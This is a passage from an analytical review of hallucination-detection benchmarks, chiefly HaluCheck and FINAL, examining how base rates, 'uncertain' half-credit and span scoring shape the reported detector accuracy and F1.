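Chen and colleagues' conclusion that natural errors are much harder to detect holds for two of these detectors, but the prompted model's F1 is lower on RAGTruth only because a smaller share of the answers contain errors. Half of the HaluEval answers contain an error, while only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers do, judging from the published scores. If the prompted model kept its HaluEval sensitivity and specificity, its precision would fall from 0.78 to about 0.45 at an 18% base rate, close to the 0.48 it actually had on RAGTruth. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate, hardly changed.

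Base rates also complicate their finding that every detector does worse on long sources. The prompted model's F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. Of the answers based on short sources, 40% were unfaithful, compared with 28% of those based on long ones. If the test answers have similar shares, this difference alone would lower F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. The trained Mistral model's F1 fell much further, from 0.73 to 0.50, so the long sources were harder for it.

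The experiment on test labels strongly supports the second property. Chen and colleagues had a language model label the test answers and scored the detectors against those labels. A prompted detector with three worked examples had an F1 of 0.93 against the model's labels, but 0.69 against the human labels. Two language models can make the same mistakes, and the detector's mistakes are then scored as correct.

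The seven properties do not include a realistic base rate. To collect enough errors, Chen and colleagues selected questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, which raised the share of unfaithful answers to 35%. This share varies by source, from 14% for questions about COVID to 50% for questions that require reasoning over a paragraph. The detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a precision of 57% on the COVID questions and 89% on the reasoning questions. TRIVIA+ labels sentences, not spans, so it cannot test whether a detector finds the exact unfaithful words.

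### HaluCheck

A benchmark can also ask for a verdict and a location together. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, do this in HaluCheck, which contains 42,980 pairs of correct and hallucinated examples in English and Chinese. It has three parts:

- **HaluReal** alters Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. The detector gets no source and has to judge the text against facts about the world.
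- **HaluFake** describes people, places and things that do not exist.
- **HaluAgent** alters records of AI agents at work, including their plans, their calls to software tools and the results.

Qiu and colleagues first found that models have high error rates for numbers and dates in practice. They then had three large open models insert three kinds of errors: facts moved from one subject to another, changed numbers, and invented details. All three models had to approve an example before it entered the dataset. People checked 100 examples from each text and agent subset and confirmed about 98% of the edits to text.

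The errors come in three degrees of subtlety:

| Degree | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Obvious | An Israeli music duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985 |
| Moderate | An Indian actress becomes Bangladeshi |
| Subtle | A song from 1941 is dated 1942, and its 29 weeks become 28 |

Models can answer "true", "false" or "uncertain" when asked whether a text contains a hallucination. "Uncertain" earns half a point, so on balanced data a model that always answered "uncertain" would have 50% accuracy, the same as one that guessed. If a model reports an error, it also has to copy the wrong words and correct them. Another language model decides whether the copied words match the annotated spans.

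Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models from six families. These are results for six of them on the English HaluReal passages:

| Model | Accuracy | "Uncertain" | Accuracy when not "uncertain" | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 91.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 81.8% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75.3% | 42.9% |
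| GPT-5-mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 25.4% |

The fourth column is calculated from the second and third. GPT-5-mini has low overall accuracy and gave a verdict on fewer than half of the passages, but when it gave one, it was right more often than Gemini 3 Flash. Whether it is the better detector depends on how the passages without a verdict are handled.

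Every English and Chinese example in HaluFake has an invented subject, so a model that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Giving half credit for uncertainty can also rank a model that never accepts an invented subject as real below one that sometimes does. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 6.8% of the English examples and was uncertain about the other 93.2%, which gave it a recall of 53.4%. Qwen3-8B accepted about 3% of the invented subjects as real, but its recall was 95.9%.

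The gap between noticing errors and locating them is wide for every model, but part of it comes from the scoring. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% but a span F1 much closer to zero. Wrong verdicts also lower span F1. If a model flags a correct passage, all its marks count as false positives, and if it passes a passage with errors, all the annotated spans count as missed. A model that perfectly locates the errors it notices would therefore still lose points for wrong verdicts. *ToolHACE* measures a different gap because it scores spans only where the detector has identified the right type of error. There, the prompted model Kimi 2.6 had an F1 of 65.9% for classifying answers and 67.8% for marking spans, so it seems to locate errors better than it notices them.

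The models found subtle errors more often than moderate ones. Averaged over the models, recall was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. One possible reason is that some subtle examples contain an invented detail as well as small changes, which gives a model more to detect.

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways to improve detection:

- **Reasoning** helped five Qwen3 models locate and correct errors. In one case, a model reasoned that Samsung televisions use Tizen, not webOS, and found an error it had otherwise missed. Reasoning also made the models less likely to answer "uncertain".
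- **Web search** usually helped the same five models more than reasoning did, but the stronger models gained little, and poor search results limited the benefit.
- **Fine-tuning** on 5,000 examples at a time improved two Qwen3 models on HaluCheck. On other datasets, they did better on Chinese text but worse on English text and agent records, so part of what they learned was probably specific to how HaluCheck inserts errors.

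HaluAgent is harder than the text parts. The highest accuracy was 72.4% in English (GPT-5.4) and 64.6% in Chinese (Gemini 3.1 Pro), and most models were close to 50% in Chinese. World knowledge helps little because a detector has to compare the user's request, the available tools, the agent's reasoning and the tool results over many steps. In one example, a tool gives an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports 8. Later steps may repeat such an error, and the detector has to find the step where it began. Planning errors were the hardest to detect, with an average recall of 73%, compared with 82% to 84% for errors in calling tools or reading their results. Faulty labels may explain some of the difficulty, since people confirmed only 84% of the edits to Chinese agent records.

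Qiu and colleagues also ran the 14 models on natural errors to see whether inserted errors are a fair test. Accuracy on HaluCheck's English text correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on natural errors in text. For English agent records, the correlation was only 0.17, although the correlation for recall alone was 0.87. HaluCheck therefore seems to rank models well for text, but accuracy on its agent records is a poor guide to performance on natural agent errors. The 14 models do not include the leading models of late 2026.

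### Asking for a verdict before a location

It seems sensible to ask a model first whether a text contains an error, and to ask where only if the answer is yes. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested this on FINAL, their set of news summaries. These are averages over four models from 2024:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all errors in one step | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Same model gives a verdict first | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
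| Separate trained classifier gives a verdict first | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Perfect verdict first | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Asking the same model to first judge whether a summary contained errors lowered recall by 15 points, because the models were too cautious and passed many summaries that did. Using a separate classifier for this judgment worked no better overall than finding errors in a single step. Telling the model that a summary definitely contained errors did not help either, since it found slightly more real errors but also reported more false ones.

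Verdicts had a higher F1 when the models listed every error and a program turned any non-empty list into "inconsistent" than when the models answered yes or no directly. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to list every error makes a model check the text more thoroughly. Current models may be less cautious when they give a verdict, so the comparison is worth repeating with the model an evaluator plans to use.

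The base rate also limits how far this result applies. About 80% of FINAL's summaries contain errors, so even a perfect first step has few clean summaries to filter out. The averages imply that the one-step method reported roughly three false errors for every four clean summaries. If only 5% of summaries contained errors and the models behaved the same way, about 7% of the reported errors would be real. A perfect first step would raise that to 72%. Where errors are rare, a first step could therefore be worth some loss of recall if it filters out nearly all clean texts.
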